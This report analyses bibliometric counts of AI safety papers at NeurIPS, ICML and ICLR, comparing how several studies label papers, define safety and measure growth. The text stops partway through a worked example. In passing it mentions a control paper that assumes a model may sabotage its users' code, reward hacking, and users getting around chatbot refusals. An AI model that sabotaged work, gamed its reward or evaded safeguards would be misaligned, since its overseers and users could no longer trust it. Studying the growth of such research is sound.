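# Bibliometric Evidence on the Growth of AI Safety Research at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

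## The conferences, the safety label and the question of cause

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through wrong aims learned in training, misuse or loss of human control. It began largely outside academic machine learning. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the threat a superhuman machine might pose to human survival. Researchers have since tried to measure how far the subject has entered the mainstream by counting safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The two most relevant counts are the Safety Research Tracker, a dataset that accompanies the 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* and covers those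 three conferences, and Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers ten. Both put safety below one percent of accepted papers in 2020 and at about six percent in 2025, but the cause of the rise is much less clear.

### How a paper gets in

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) dates from 1987 and now meets each December. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held its 43rd meeting in July 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the youngest of the three, first met in 2013. All three accept work from across machine learning, so safety papers compete with papers on optimization, robotics or protein structure. The figures below come from the fact sheets that NeurIPS (2025), ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026) issued for their latest meetings.

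| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Attendance, including online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | about 26,400 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% | about 22,800 on opening day |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27.4% | about 10,000 |

The counts in the literature mostly concern the main track, the principal peer-reviewed programme of each conference. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) describes how papers are submitted and reviewed there. Authors upload an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, excluding references and appendices, to the website OpenReview. The organizers may reject a paper that breaks the rules without sending it to reviewers (a desk rejection). Reviewers score the rest, the authors respond to the criticisms, and an area chair, supervised by a senior area chair, weighs the reviews and responses. The programme chairs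 then try to apply the same standard across the conference.

Reviewer scores alone do not determine which papers are accepted. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs describe accepting papers that reviewers disliked because an area chair argued for them, and rejecting highly rated papers after an area chair found serious flaws. The acceptance rate also depends on whether withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports that 5,042 papers were withdrawn before any decision. Of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, about 39 percent were accepted.

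Acceptance matters because the leading conferences have the standing in machine learning that leading journals have in most sciences. Hiring committees and funders read a list of NeurIPS papers much as a biologist would read a list of papers in *Cell*. The Chinese CCF ranking grades NeurIPS A and the Brazilian Qualis ranking grades it A1, according to MyHuiban, a site that lists conferences. Aarhus University's *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers* (2026) presents the acceptance of thirteen papers from one of the university's research sections as a major research milestone.

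The same selectivity makes the three conferences a poor gauge of how much research exists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024. By the Safety Research Tracker's totals, the three conferences accepted 8,905 papers that year, or roughly 3.5 percent as many. A good deal of safety work appears instead as preprints, company reports, blog posts or papers at workshops, the smaller and less formal meetings attached to each conference. A count of accepted papers therefore mainly measures how far the wider profession has accepted safety research, and the Safety Research Tracker's creators ask readers to interpret their numbers this way.

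Some details of the process bear on any such count:

- The main track is not the whole conference. NeurIPS runs separate tracks for position papers and for datasets and evaluations, and its 2026 call for papers bars authors from switching between them. A new test for dangerous behaviour in language models may well land outside the main track, where a main-track count will miss it.
- Reviewers have to know a subject to judge it. The NeurIPS chairs concede that their pool may lack people qualified to handle new topics such as large language models (LLMs). Some of the later growth in safety papers could therefore come from better-informed reviewers, with no change in what authors submit, though nobody appears to have measured this.
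- The rules change. For 2027 ICLR will cap submissions at twenty papers per author and at one for new authors. If safety draws an unusual number of newcomers, its figures could dip for reasons that have nothing to do with interest in the subject.

### Counts and shares

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. It uses the titles and abstracts of papers, their authors and the authors' employers, the funders they acknowledge and the works they cite. Researchers can use this information to count papers on a subject, see who funds them, or map who writes with whom. Stanford HAI gives the usual warning about such data, that volume does not measure quality and no database is complete.

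The number of papers on a subject per year is a misleading measure of interest when the conferences are growing. According to the Safety Research Tracker, the three conferences together accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 12,249 in 2025. A subject that made up one percent of accepted papers in both years would have grown from 37 papers to 122. Researchers working on it would have felt a boom, even though its share of the field's attention had not increased.

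The safety share, meaning safety papers as a percentage of all accepted papers in a year, corrects for the growth of the conferences. Growth in the number of safety papers equals growth in the number of accepted papers multiplied by growth in the safety share. In the Tracker's data from 2019 to 2026, the number of accepted papers rose about 4.4-fold and the safety share about 25-fold, which together give a 111-fold rise in the number of safety papers. Silva and Oduro report shares because only the rise in the share measures a change in what machine learning researchers work on.

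Shares are also less affected by missing data than counts. The Tracker's 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which has not met yet, so its count for the year will be low. The share should still be reasonably accurate, since the three conferences have had similar safety shares so far.

The count is a better guide than the share to whether a subject has enough papers to fill a workshop, or enough experienced authors to review one another. And when the starting point is tiny, a few papers more or less can change the growth in a share a lot. The Tracker found nine safety papers in 2019. If it had found twelve, the 25-fold rise would have been 19-fold. Multiples measured from 2019 or 2020 are therefore less reliable than the percentages for recent years.

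Neither measure separates authors' choices from the conferences'. Safety's share of accepted papers can rise because researchers submit more safety papers or because reviewers judge them more favorably, and data on accepted papers alone cannot distinguish the two.

### What counts as a safety paper

Counting safety papers requires a way to identify them, and researchers do not agree on one. Two definitions are common. The narrow one covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), misuse and loss of control. The broad one adds general research on making any machine learning model dependable: robustness to unusual inputs, well-calibrated estimates of uncertainty, formal verification and explanations of a model's outputs.

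*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, an ICLR paper that tests whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgments, fits the narrow definition. *AI Control*, from ICML 2024, also fits it. The paper assumes that a powerful model may be trying to sabotage its users' code and looks for ways to get useful work out of the model anyway.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, also from ICLR, measures how badly image classifiers perform on blurred, noisy or snowy pictures. It counts as safety only under the broad definition. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, listed under probabilistic methods in Hugging Face's collection of ICML papers, addresses how to represent uncertainty that comes from a model's lack of knowledge. It also falls outside the narrow definition, although such work would certainly benefit self-driving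 cars.

The broad definition of safety has precedents. In the Alignment Forum thread *What are good alignment conference papers*, a contributor classes both the paper on corrupted images and the one on human values as safety research. A 2019 ICLR workshop was about as broad in scope. According to Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, its programme included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, as well as fairness and verification.

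Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because it matches the risks that trigger action under leading AI companies' safety policies. They put robustness of ordinary models, uncertainty and most explanation methods into a separate class, so that general gains in reliability would not be counted as safety research. Roytburg and Miller include robustness in their definition. The choice of definition changes the totals considerably.

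The definition of safety research also affects explanations of its growth. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on fooling a narrow image classifier is reliability research, while a paper on fooling a language model is safety research. A researcher who switches from the first topic to the second therefore starts producing papers that count as safety research, even if their motive has not changed. A narrow count will include some growth of this kind whenever language models become popular.

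### Two candidate causes

One explanation for the growth is field-building, meaning deliberate spending and organizing to bring researchers into a subject and give it academic standing. Its first landmark in machine learning is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned a philosophical worry into a technical agenda. As Roytburg and Miller summarize it, the agenda had five problems:

1. avoiding harmful side effects
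2. preventing reward hacking
3. supervising systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check fully
4. letting a system explore without doing damage
5. keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those of its training

None of these requires a belief in superhuman machines, and a doctoral student could start on any of them. The ICLR workshop followed in 2019, the first year that ICLR had workshops on set topics. Krakovna, who helped organize it, says one of its main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) offered a newer agenda, which also included robustness.

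Money and training are harder to tie to a date because they continued year after year. The acknowledgments of safety papers name the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, as well as programmes such as MATS and SPAR, which pair newcomers with experienced safety researchers. MATS began in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Roytburg and Miller think effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has heavily influenced the field's direction. In 2023 and 2024, organizers also held safety socials at all three conferences, with 150 to 300 people at each, according to an event proposal on ICLR's site.

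The rival explanation is the LLM surge, the rapid growth of research on large language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Stanford HAI counts about 34,000 publications on generative AI in 2024 and describes the growth as sharp. It also finds that uploads of models to Hugging Face, a public repository, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, which gave academics far more models to study. Even without a grantmaker's suggestion, researchers who work with language models soon meet questions that the narrow definition counts as safety, such as why a model refuses some requests, how users get around the refusals, and what its internal computations represent.

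Conference schedules make the timing hard to interpret. NeurIPS 2026 closed submissions in May for a meeting in December. On the same schedule, a team that began work the day ChatGPT came out had a little over five months to submit to NeurIPS 2023. ICLR meets in spring and takes papers the previous autumn, so the papers at ICLR 2023 were submitted before ChatGPT's release. The first full year in which a surge caused by ChatGPT could appear at all three conferences was 2024. People who entered safety through a fellowship in 2021 or 2022 would have published their first papers at about the same time, which makes the two causes hard to tell apart. The causes can also reinforce each other, since a donor who tries ChatGPT may decide to fund safety research.

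The date when safety became a recognized area at these conferences depends partly on what counts as recognition. It could mean that safety makes up a few percent of accepted papers, that it has its own entry on the list of topics from which authors choose, or that there are reviewers who know its literature. These may have happened in different years.

Crediting field-building with part of the rise in safety papers means claiming that fewer would have appeared if ChatGPT had come out when it did but nobody had spent the preceding years paying and training people to work on safety. Counts of accepted papers show when the rise happened and how large it was, but not how many papers would have appeared without that work.

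## Counts from classifying every accepted paper

Two studies have measured the growth of safety research by using a language model to classify every accepted paper from its title and abstract. The Safety Research Tracker covers 2019 to 2026, and the ten-conference study by Silva and Oduro covers 2020 to 2025. Both use the narrow definition of safety.

Reading every paper suits a subject that started out very small. A random tenth of the 2019 papers would probably have included at most one of the nine safety papers that the Tracker's creators found for that year. A keyword search can also cover every paper, but many of the words that safety researchers use have other meanings in machine learning. "Bias" can be a statistical property or a social one, and Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" can also mean lining up two images.

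### How each study labelled its papers

The Tracker's creators collected 55,794 papers and gave each title and abstract to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model had to place the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, with the subtitle "frontier & misalignment"
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities, which takes in nearly everything else

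The creators revised their instructions to the model as they went to try to make its labels fit their criteria. The model assigns each paper only one class, even when two could apply. For example, a study of why chatbots state falsehoods could go under safety or truthfulness. The creators acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are unclear, and they have published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can dispute it.

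The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety papers. It then assigned each one a subject from a list of 17, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and scored how central safety is to the paper on a seven-point scale. The totals for the 17 subjects add up to 2,328, so the count excludes no papers for scoring low.

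Silva and Oduro split the work into a quick reading of everything and a slower reading of the likely candidates:

1. They collected 69,344 main-track papers and dropped 54 that had no usable abstract, which left 69,290. None of the 54 came from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.
2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a newer version of the Tracker's model, screened the titles and abstracts. It sorted them into four classes much like the Tracker's and put 3,172 papers (4.6 percent) under safety.
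3. A later release of the same model read those candidates again, with about 4,100 words of instructions that included worked examples of difficult cases. It scored how central safety was to each paper. Papers with the lowest score left the study, and 2,182 remained.

Silva and Oduro deliberately made the screen over-inclusive. They instructed the model to classify uncertain cases as safety or ethics, because the second reading can remove a paper that does not belong but cannot recover one the screen discarded. They estimate that working in two stages cost about 81 percent less than applying the full instructions to every paper.

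The motivation gate is a test of how central safety is to a paper. A paper scores 1 if safety is a side note, 2 if it is one of two equally important goals, and 3 if it is the main goal. For example, a paper on a faster training method that mentions a possible benefit for alignment in its last sentence would score 1 and be excluded. A paper that aims to make a model both more helpful and harder to misuse would score 2 and stay. About 69 percent of the safety candidates passed.

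The second reading could not change a paper's class, so a safety paper that the screen had put among the ethics papers stayed there, even when the second model's output indicated that safety would fit better. These errors lower the safety count slightly, while the lenient screen raises it.

### The yearly counts

Silva and Oduro give counts of safety papers for four of their six years. Subtracting those from their total of 2,182 leaves 126 papers for the other two years, 2021 and 2022, combined.

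| Year | Tracker: accepted | Tracker: safety | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: accepted | Safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 8,302 | 126 with 2022 | 0.7% with 2022 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 8,633 | see 2021 | see 2021 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
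| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – | – |

The two studies' shares differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points in the four years for which both give a figure. Both series rise most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 percent to about 4 percent.

Both series kept rising after 2024, and neither has begun to level off. The Tracker's share rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. The share in Silva and Oduro's data rose by about 2.5 points in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025. Relative growth is slowing, however, because a rise from 4% to 6% is proportionally smaller than a rise from 1.5% to 4%.

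The share of accepted papers counted as safety research in the Tracker had already more than doubled by 2023, from 0.7 percent in 2021 to 1.5 percent, though this rests on 31 safety papers in 2021 and 101 in 2023. Of the safety papers in the Tracker, 91 percent date from 2024 or later.

A fair comparison of 2025 and 2026 leaves NeurIPS out of both years. ICML and ICLR together accepted 7,033 papers in 2025, according to Silva and Oduro's totals. If 6.1 percent of those were safety papers, as in the Tracker's data for all three conferences, ICML and ICLR had about 430 in 2025 and more than twice as many in 2026. Much of that increase comes from the conferences' growth, since they accepted about 70 percent more papers in 2026.

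No published count includes NeurIPS 2026 yet. If NeurIPS accepts about as many papers as in 2025 and only 6.1 percent of them are about safety, the 2026 share for the three conferences would be 7.7 percent. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several of their ten conferences had not published their proceedings.

### Conference growth and share growth

Between 2019 and 2025 the number of safety papers in the Tracker rose from 9 to 744, or about 83-fold. The years 2019 and 2025 make a fair comparison because both include all three conferences. The increase splits into two factors:

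- Growth in accepted papers: 12,249 ÷ 2,701 = 4.54
- Growth in the safety share: 6.07% ÷ 0.333% = 18.2
- Growth in safety papers: 4.54 × 18.2 = about 83

If safety had kept its 2019 share of papers while the conferences grew, there would have been about 41 safety papers in 2025. If the conferences had stayed at their 2019 size while safety's share grew, there would have been about 164. The actual number is far higher than both because safety's share grew while the conferences also became much larger. Of the 735 additional papers, about 32 come from conference growth alone, about 155 from share growth alone, and the remaining 548 from the two together.

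The balance between the factors changed over time:

| Period (Tracker) | Accepted papers | Safety share | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | × 2.5 | × 4.6 | × 11 |
| 2023 to 2024 | × 1.3 | × 2.7 | × 3.7 |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.4 | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |
| 2019 to 2025 | × 4.5 | × 18 | × 83 |

By 2025 the two factors were almost equal: conference growth contributed nearly as much to that year's doubling as the rise in safety's share.

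The conferences were already growing before the jump in safety papers in 2024. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), a study of how well researchers document their experiments, counts papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. The total rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, an average of about 26 percent a year. IJCAI did not meet in 2014, which exaggerates the rise somewhat. The Tracker's totals grew at a similar rate, about 27 percent a year, between 2019 and 2024. Accepted papers rose by about a third from 2023 to 2024 while safety papers nearly quadrupled, so conference growth can't account for the jump.

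The 18-fold rise in share starts from only nine papers. Measured from 2020, when the Tracker has 26 papers, the rise is about 8.6-fold. Silva and Oduro report a larger rise over the same five years, 13-fold, mainly because their 2020 share was 0.5 percent and the Tracker's was 0.7 percent. From 2023 to 2025, when the numbers are larger, the two studies are much closer, with the share rising about 4.0-fold in the Tracker and about 4.3-fold in Silva and Oduro's ten-conference data.

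The motivation gate also affects the growth multiple. Silva and Oduro report that the share of papers that passed the screen was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year, although their totals imply an average closer to 1.4 for safety. They take the similar shape of the two lines as evidence that the lenient screen did not create the growth, which is a fair conclusion about the shape. Adding a constant gap of about 1.5 points to the confirmed share turns 0.5 percent into roughly 2 percent, and 6.4 percent into roughly 8 percent. The share that passed the screen would then have grown about fourfold, compared with 13-fold for the confirmed share. Both shares rise by about six percentage points.

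The better multiple depends on what the gate removed. A screen that wrongly admits a fixed fraction of all papers would produce a constant gap like this one, and the 13-fold figure would then be right. The removed papers might instead be real safety work that gave the subject little prominence. On the figures above, only about a quarter of safety candidates passed the gate in 2020, compared with about four-fifths in 2025. Silva and Oduro favor this second explanation, writing that safety "became more committed as it grew." If they are right, part of the rise comes from authors putting safety at the center of papers that would once have mentioned it in passing.

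Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, ran a keyword search for safety terms in titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences. They found about 600 papers in 2022, or 9 percent, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12 percent. Most of the additional papers come from the growth of the conferences, because the share grew by only a third, whereas in the Tracker it grew more than sixfold over the same three years.

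Much of the gap arises because Chalkidis and Søgaard include fairness, toxic language and factual accuracy, which already had a large literature in 2022. Their search is also cruder, because its basic list of safety terms includes "risk", a standard word in statistics for a model's expected error. They made some terms more specific for the conference papers but did not check the matches by hand. The full counts are therefore better evidence under the narrow definition, but the keyword search suggests that the steep rise is specific to that definition and that research on AI harms in general grew much less as a share of the field.

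### How much the agreement proves

The two full counts match closely, but the studies have too much in common for this to be strong confirmation. About 59 percent of the papers that Silva and Oduro classified come from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so almost all of those are also in the Tracker. Both studies used versions of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and gave it only titles and abstracts. If DeepSeek's models tend to misclassify, say, ordinary research on controlling language models as alignment research, the error will appear in both counts.

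The categories are also nearly the same. Three of the four classes have almost identical names in the two studies, including the subtitle "frontier & misalignment". All 17 of the Tracker's safety subjects are among the 19 that Silva and Oduro list. The two additions are evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, and external auditing.

Neither study cites the other, and it is unclear whether one drew on the other. The Tracker probably came first, since its creators looked for an existing dataset of this kind and found none. They made their code and instructions public. Silva and Oduro attribute their list of subjects to published research agendas, including one from Anthropic's alignment team, and two groups working from the same agendas might well arrive at similar subjects. The matching class names suggest a common source, but neither study identifies one.

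For NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR combined, both studies count 3,669 accepted papers in 2020, 4,998 in 2022 and 6,619 in 2023. These matches are no evidence that one study borrowed from the other, because two complete collections of the same proceedings should have the same totals. The totals differ by one paper in 2024 and by 70 in 2025. The largest difference is in 2021, when the Tracker has 298 more papers, for no stated reason. Using the smaller total would raise the Tracker's safety share for that year only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.71 percent.

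The agreement does count against some ordinary errors, since a fault in one team's code, a badly incomplete collection or an odd phrase in one set of instructions would probably have made the two series differ. Silva and Oduro also had Gemma 4, a model from outside the DeepSeek family, repeat both stages on samples of their papers. Its results agreed closely with their screen, which makes it less likely that the trend is a peculiarity of DeepSeek's models. But Gemma 4 used the same instructions, so this check did not test the definition of safety behind them.

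Two studies can also reach similar totals by counting different papers. In Silva and Oduro's data, more than half of the 34 safety papers from 2020 are about understanding how models work internally. The Tracker's largest subject from 2020 to 2022 is adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Some of the difference may come from the seven additional conferences, but the two studies probably counted partly different papers in those years.

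For 2025, subtracting the Tracker's 744 safety papers from Silva and Oduro's 1,282 leaves 538 for the seven conferences that only Silva and Oduro cover. That would be 6.9 percent of the papers accepted there, which is plausible, but the subtraction assumes that both studies classify the same NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers as safety. Comparing the two sets of labels paper by paper would test this. The Tracker's labels are public, and Silva and Oduro have promised to release theirs once a venue accepts their paper.

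## How definitions and labelling errors change the counts

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those from Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study, which had sorted papers from many of the same conferences into safety and ethics. The two teams mostly agreed about which papers were ethics research, but they disagreed about nearly three-quarters of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety. Silva and Oduro did not compare their labels with the Tracker's.

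### Two labels for the same paper

Silva and Oduro matched papers by title, conference and year, and found 4,317 that both teams had labelled. Each row of the table shows how Silva and Oduro's screen had classified the papers in one of the co-authorship study's categories.

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
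| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Only about 514 of the 1,882 safety papers also counted as safety papers under the narrow definition. That figure overstates the overlap because it comes from the lenient first screen, before the motivation gate. Agreement was lowest at NeurIPS, where the labels matched for only 37.3 percent of papers, compared with 96.6 percent at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

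The disagreement starts with how Roytburg and Miller found their papers. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and filtered them twice:

1. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand from surveys of the two fields, and kept every paper that matched at least one. This left 11,831 papers.
2. They gave those papers, eight at a time, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and asked whether each paper's main topic was AI safety, AI ethics or neither. This left 6,442.

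Some of the safety keywords are specific to the subject, such as "reward hacking" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). Others, such as "testing", "validation" and "out-of-distribution", are common throughout machine learning. In a trial on 225 papers whose subject was already known, the safety keywords caught 90.7 percent of the safety papers but had a false positive rate of 41.3 percent. That false positive rate was the reason for adding Gemini. The 90.7 percent figure is probably too high, because the safety papers in the trial came from the same surveys as the keywords.

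The instructions given to Gemini defined safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. This is close to the broad definition, which explains why Silva and Oduro class 31 percent of the papers as reliability. Both teams could read a reliability paper correctly and still label it differently.

The 32 percent in general machine learning, about 604 papers, are harder to explain. Silva and Oduro say these papers use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning, where a system trained on old records is cautious about actions that rarely appear in them. But Gemini was instructed to look past keywords to each paper's core content, and it still classified these papers as safety or a neighbouring subject. Either Gemini included a good deal of ordinary research or DeepSeek's model excluded some real safety work.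 Finding out would require reading a sample of the 604 papers, which Silva and Oduro do not report doing.

In practice, the broad definition did not include everything that the narrow one did. The percentages in the table imply that about 680 of the matched papers were safety papers under Silva and Oduro's screen. Silva and Oduro confirmed 900 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 alone, so at least 220 are missing from the matched set. Some may have failed to match because their titles changed. Others probably contained none of the 216 keywords, so they never reached Gemini.

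The choice of definition affects the apparent growth of AI safety research even more than its apparent size. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems, which would include most ethics research. Adding Silva and Oduro's ethics papers to their safety papers gives 352 papers in 2020 (5.1 percent of the total) and 2,495 in 2025 (12.4 percent). This combined share grows 2.4-fold, compared with 13-fold for safety alone. The rises in percentage points are similar, at about seven for the combined share and six for safety alone.

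Definitions of AI safety also differ on whether to include research on bias and privacy. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a group at Georgetown University that estimates research output by field, counts work on biased AI systems as safety but leaves out most research on training models without exposing private data. Silva and Oduro classify both as ethics. ETO's *How We Define AI Safety Tools* acknowledges that AI safety has no objective definition, so any measurement of the field is imprecise and ETO's own numbers are estimates.

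### The robustness rule

Silva and Oduro count research on adversarial robustness as safety research only when it concerns language models or agents, so a robustness researcher can enter the count just by switching to those systems.

A hypothetical conference accepts 1,000 papers every year. Fifty of them are about attacks every year, and ten are about other safety topics.

| Papers per 1,000 | Earlier year | Later year |
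|---|---|---|
| Attacks on image classifiers | 45 | 10 |
| Attacks on language models | 5 | 40 |
| Other safety topics | 10 | 10 |
| **Safety share, attacks on language models only** | **1.5%** | **5.0%** |
| **Safety share, all attacks** | **6.0%** | **6.0%** |

In this example, the safety share more than triples under the first rule and stays flat under the second. The same researchers study attacks throughout, but those who account for 35 of the papers switch from images to text.

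The rule is still defensible, because a chatbot that an attacker can persuade to explain how to make a weapon poses a different risk from an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon, and the defences differ too. The researchers in the example are doing something new, but their papers reflect the growing popularity of language models, so they are weaker evidence that concern about safety spread.

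Silva and Oduro also split privacy research between ethics and safety. They class methods for protecting personal data during training as ethics, and attacks that extract training data from a large language model as safety. They are less strict about interpretability, counting even work on toy models as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason.

Their totals put an upper limit on the effect of the robustness rule. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness, the two subjects about attacks, make up 549 of their 2,182 safety papers. If all 549 were from 2025 and none should have been counted, the 2025 share would fall from 6.4 to 3.6 percent, still more than seven times the 2020 share. The true effect must be smaller because some of those papers are older.

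The robustness rule is the clearest case of a wider dependence on language models. In Silva and Oduro's data, research on attacking, constraining or probing models for threats rose from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025. Much of this research, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, could hardly have existed before chatbots. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would reason, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent.

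The Tracker's published method includes no rule for robustness papers, but its classifier may have been more lenient, at least at first. Adversarial robustness was the Tracker's largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, when few researchers were attacking language models, so the classifier probably counted some attacks on other kinds of model. Including those papers would raise the starting share, which fits the Tracker's higher figure for 2020, and make later growth look smaller.

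Over the whole period the difference disappears. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up 25 percent of safety papers in both datasets.

### Checks on the labels

To check their screen against Gemma 4, Silva and Oduro sampled 400 papers, 100 from each class, and weighted the results to represent the full collection. Gemma's decisions to keep or drop a paper matched those of DeepSeek's model 98 percent of the time, and their decisions at the motivation gate matched 85 percent of the time.

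Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Two models that each dropped 88 percent of papers at random would agree on about 79 percent of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed every time. The screen's kappa was 0.89, which is very good, but that figure covers only the decision to keep a paper as either safety or ethics. When the models had to choose among all four classes, kappa was 0.85.

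The gate scored only 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.61. Working backwards from the published figures, chance agreement must have been about 72 percent:

(0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.46

Chance agreement is high because most papers passed. DeepSeek's model passed 77 percent of the safety and ethics candidates, and the figures imply that Gemma passed about 91 percent. Nearly all the disagreements would then be papers that Gemma passed and DeepSeek's model rejected. Silva and Oduro point out that kappa falls sharply when one answer dominates. They also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, at 0.79, but still call the gate their weakest label.

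This weakness affects the growth figures, because the gate accounts for the difference between a fourfold and a 13-fold rise in share. Gemma, a second model given the same instructions, apparently applied a looser standard. If it had been used as the gate, the confirmed share would probably have been larger in every year and the growth multiple smaller.

One of the two researchers then read the title and abstract of every paper on which the models disagreed. At the gate, this reader agreed with DeepSeek's model in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter standard. At the screen, the reader agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. All 18 were papers that DeepSeek's model had kept and the reader would have dropped, such as papers about statistical bias, but the gate is meant to remove papers like these.

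Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this check cannot detect a paper that both models got wrong. Only one person judged the disagreements, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

Mistakes that both models make matter most among the roughly 61,000 papers that the screen discarded. The sample included 200 of these. If both models had wrongly dropped one percent of the discarded papers, the sample would contain two such papers on average, and the reader would not have looked at them because the models agreed. Among all the discarded papers there would be about 600, more than a quarter of the confirmed safety total.

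Roytburg and Miller had two annotators check their filter on 120 papers that had passed the keyword search. The annotators agreed with each other on 111 papers, and Gemini agreed with one of them on 109 and the other on 113. The paper reports a kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so this looks like raw agreement mislabelled as kappa. The true kappa would be lower. The test shows that Gemini could apply the broad definition much as its creators would. It doesn't show whether anyone else would choose that definition, which was the problem with the 1,882 matched papers.

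The Tracker's creators give no measured error rate in their description of the method.

### Errors around a small starting number

The Tracker's headline growth would be uncertain even if every label were correct, because it is measured from a starting count of nine papers. The number of safety papers accepted in a year depends partly on luck, such as which authors finish in time and which reviewers they get. If papers arrive independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. A count of nine then gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.1 to 17.1 for the underlying average.

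The table applies the same calculation to later starting years. It treats the 2026 share as exact, since its 999 papers add little uncertainty.

| Starting year | Safety papers | Plausible average | Growth in share to 2026 | Plausible growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 25-fold | 13 to 55-fold |
| 2020 | 26 | 17.0 to 38.1 | 12-fold | 8 to 18-fold |
| 2023 | 101 | 82 to 123 | 5.5-fold | 4.5 to 6.7-fold |

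The 25-fold rise could as easily be 15-fold or 50-fold. Growth since 2023 is much better established, with a lower limit of more than fourfold in three years.

Classification errors distort the multiple in a different way. A classifier has a sensitivity, the fraction of true safety papers that it finds, and a false positive rate, the fraction of other papers that it wrongly labels safety. The measured share combines the two:

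measured share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose the classifier finds 90 percent of safety papers and mislabels 0.2 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a task like this. Suppose also that the true share rose from 0.2 percent to 8.5 percent:

- Start: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.2% × 99.8% = 0.38%
- End: 0.9 × 8.5% + 0.2% × 91.5% = 7.8%

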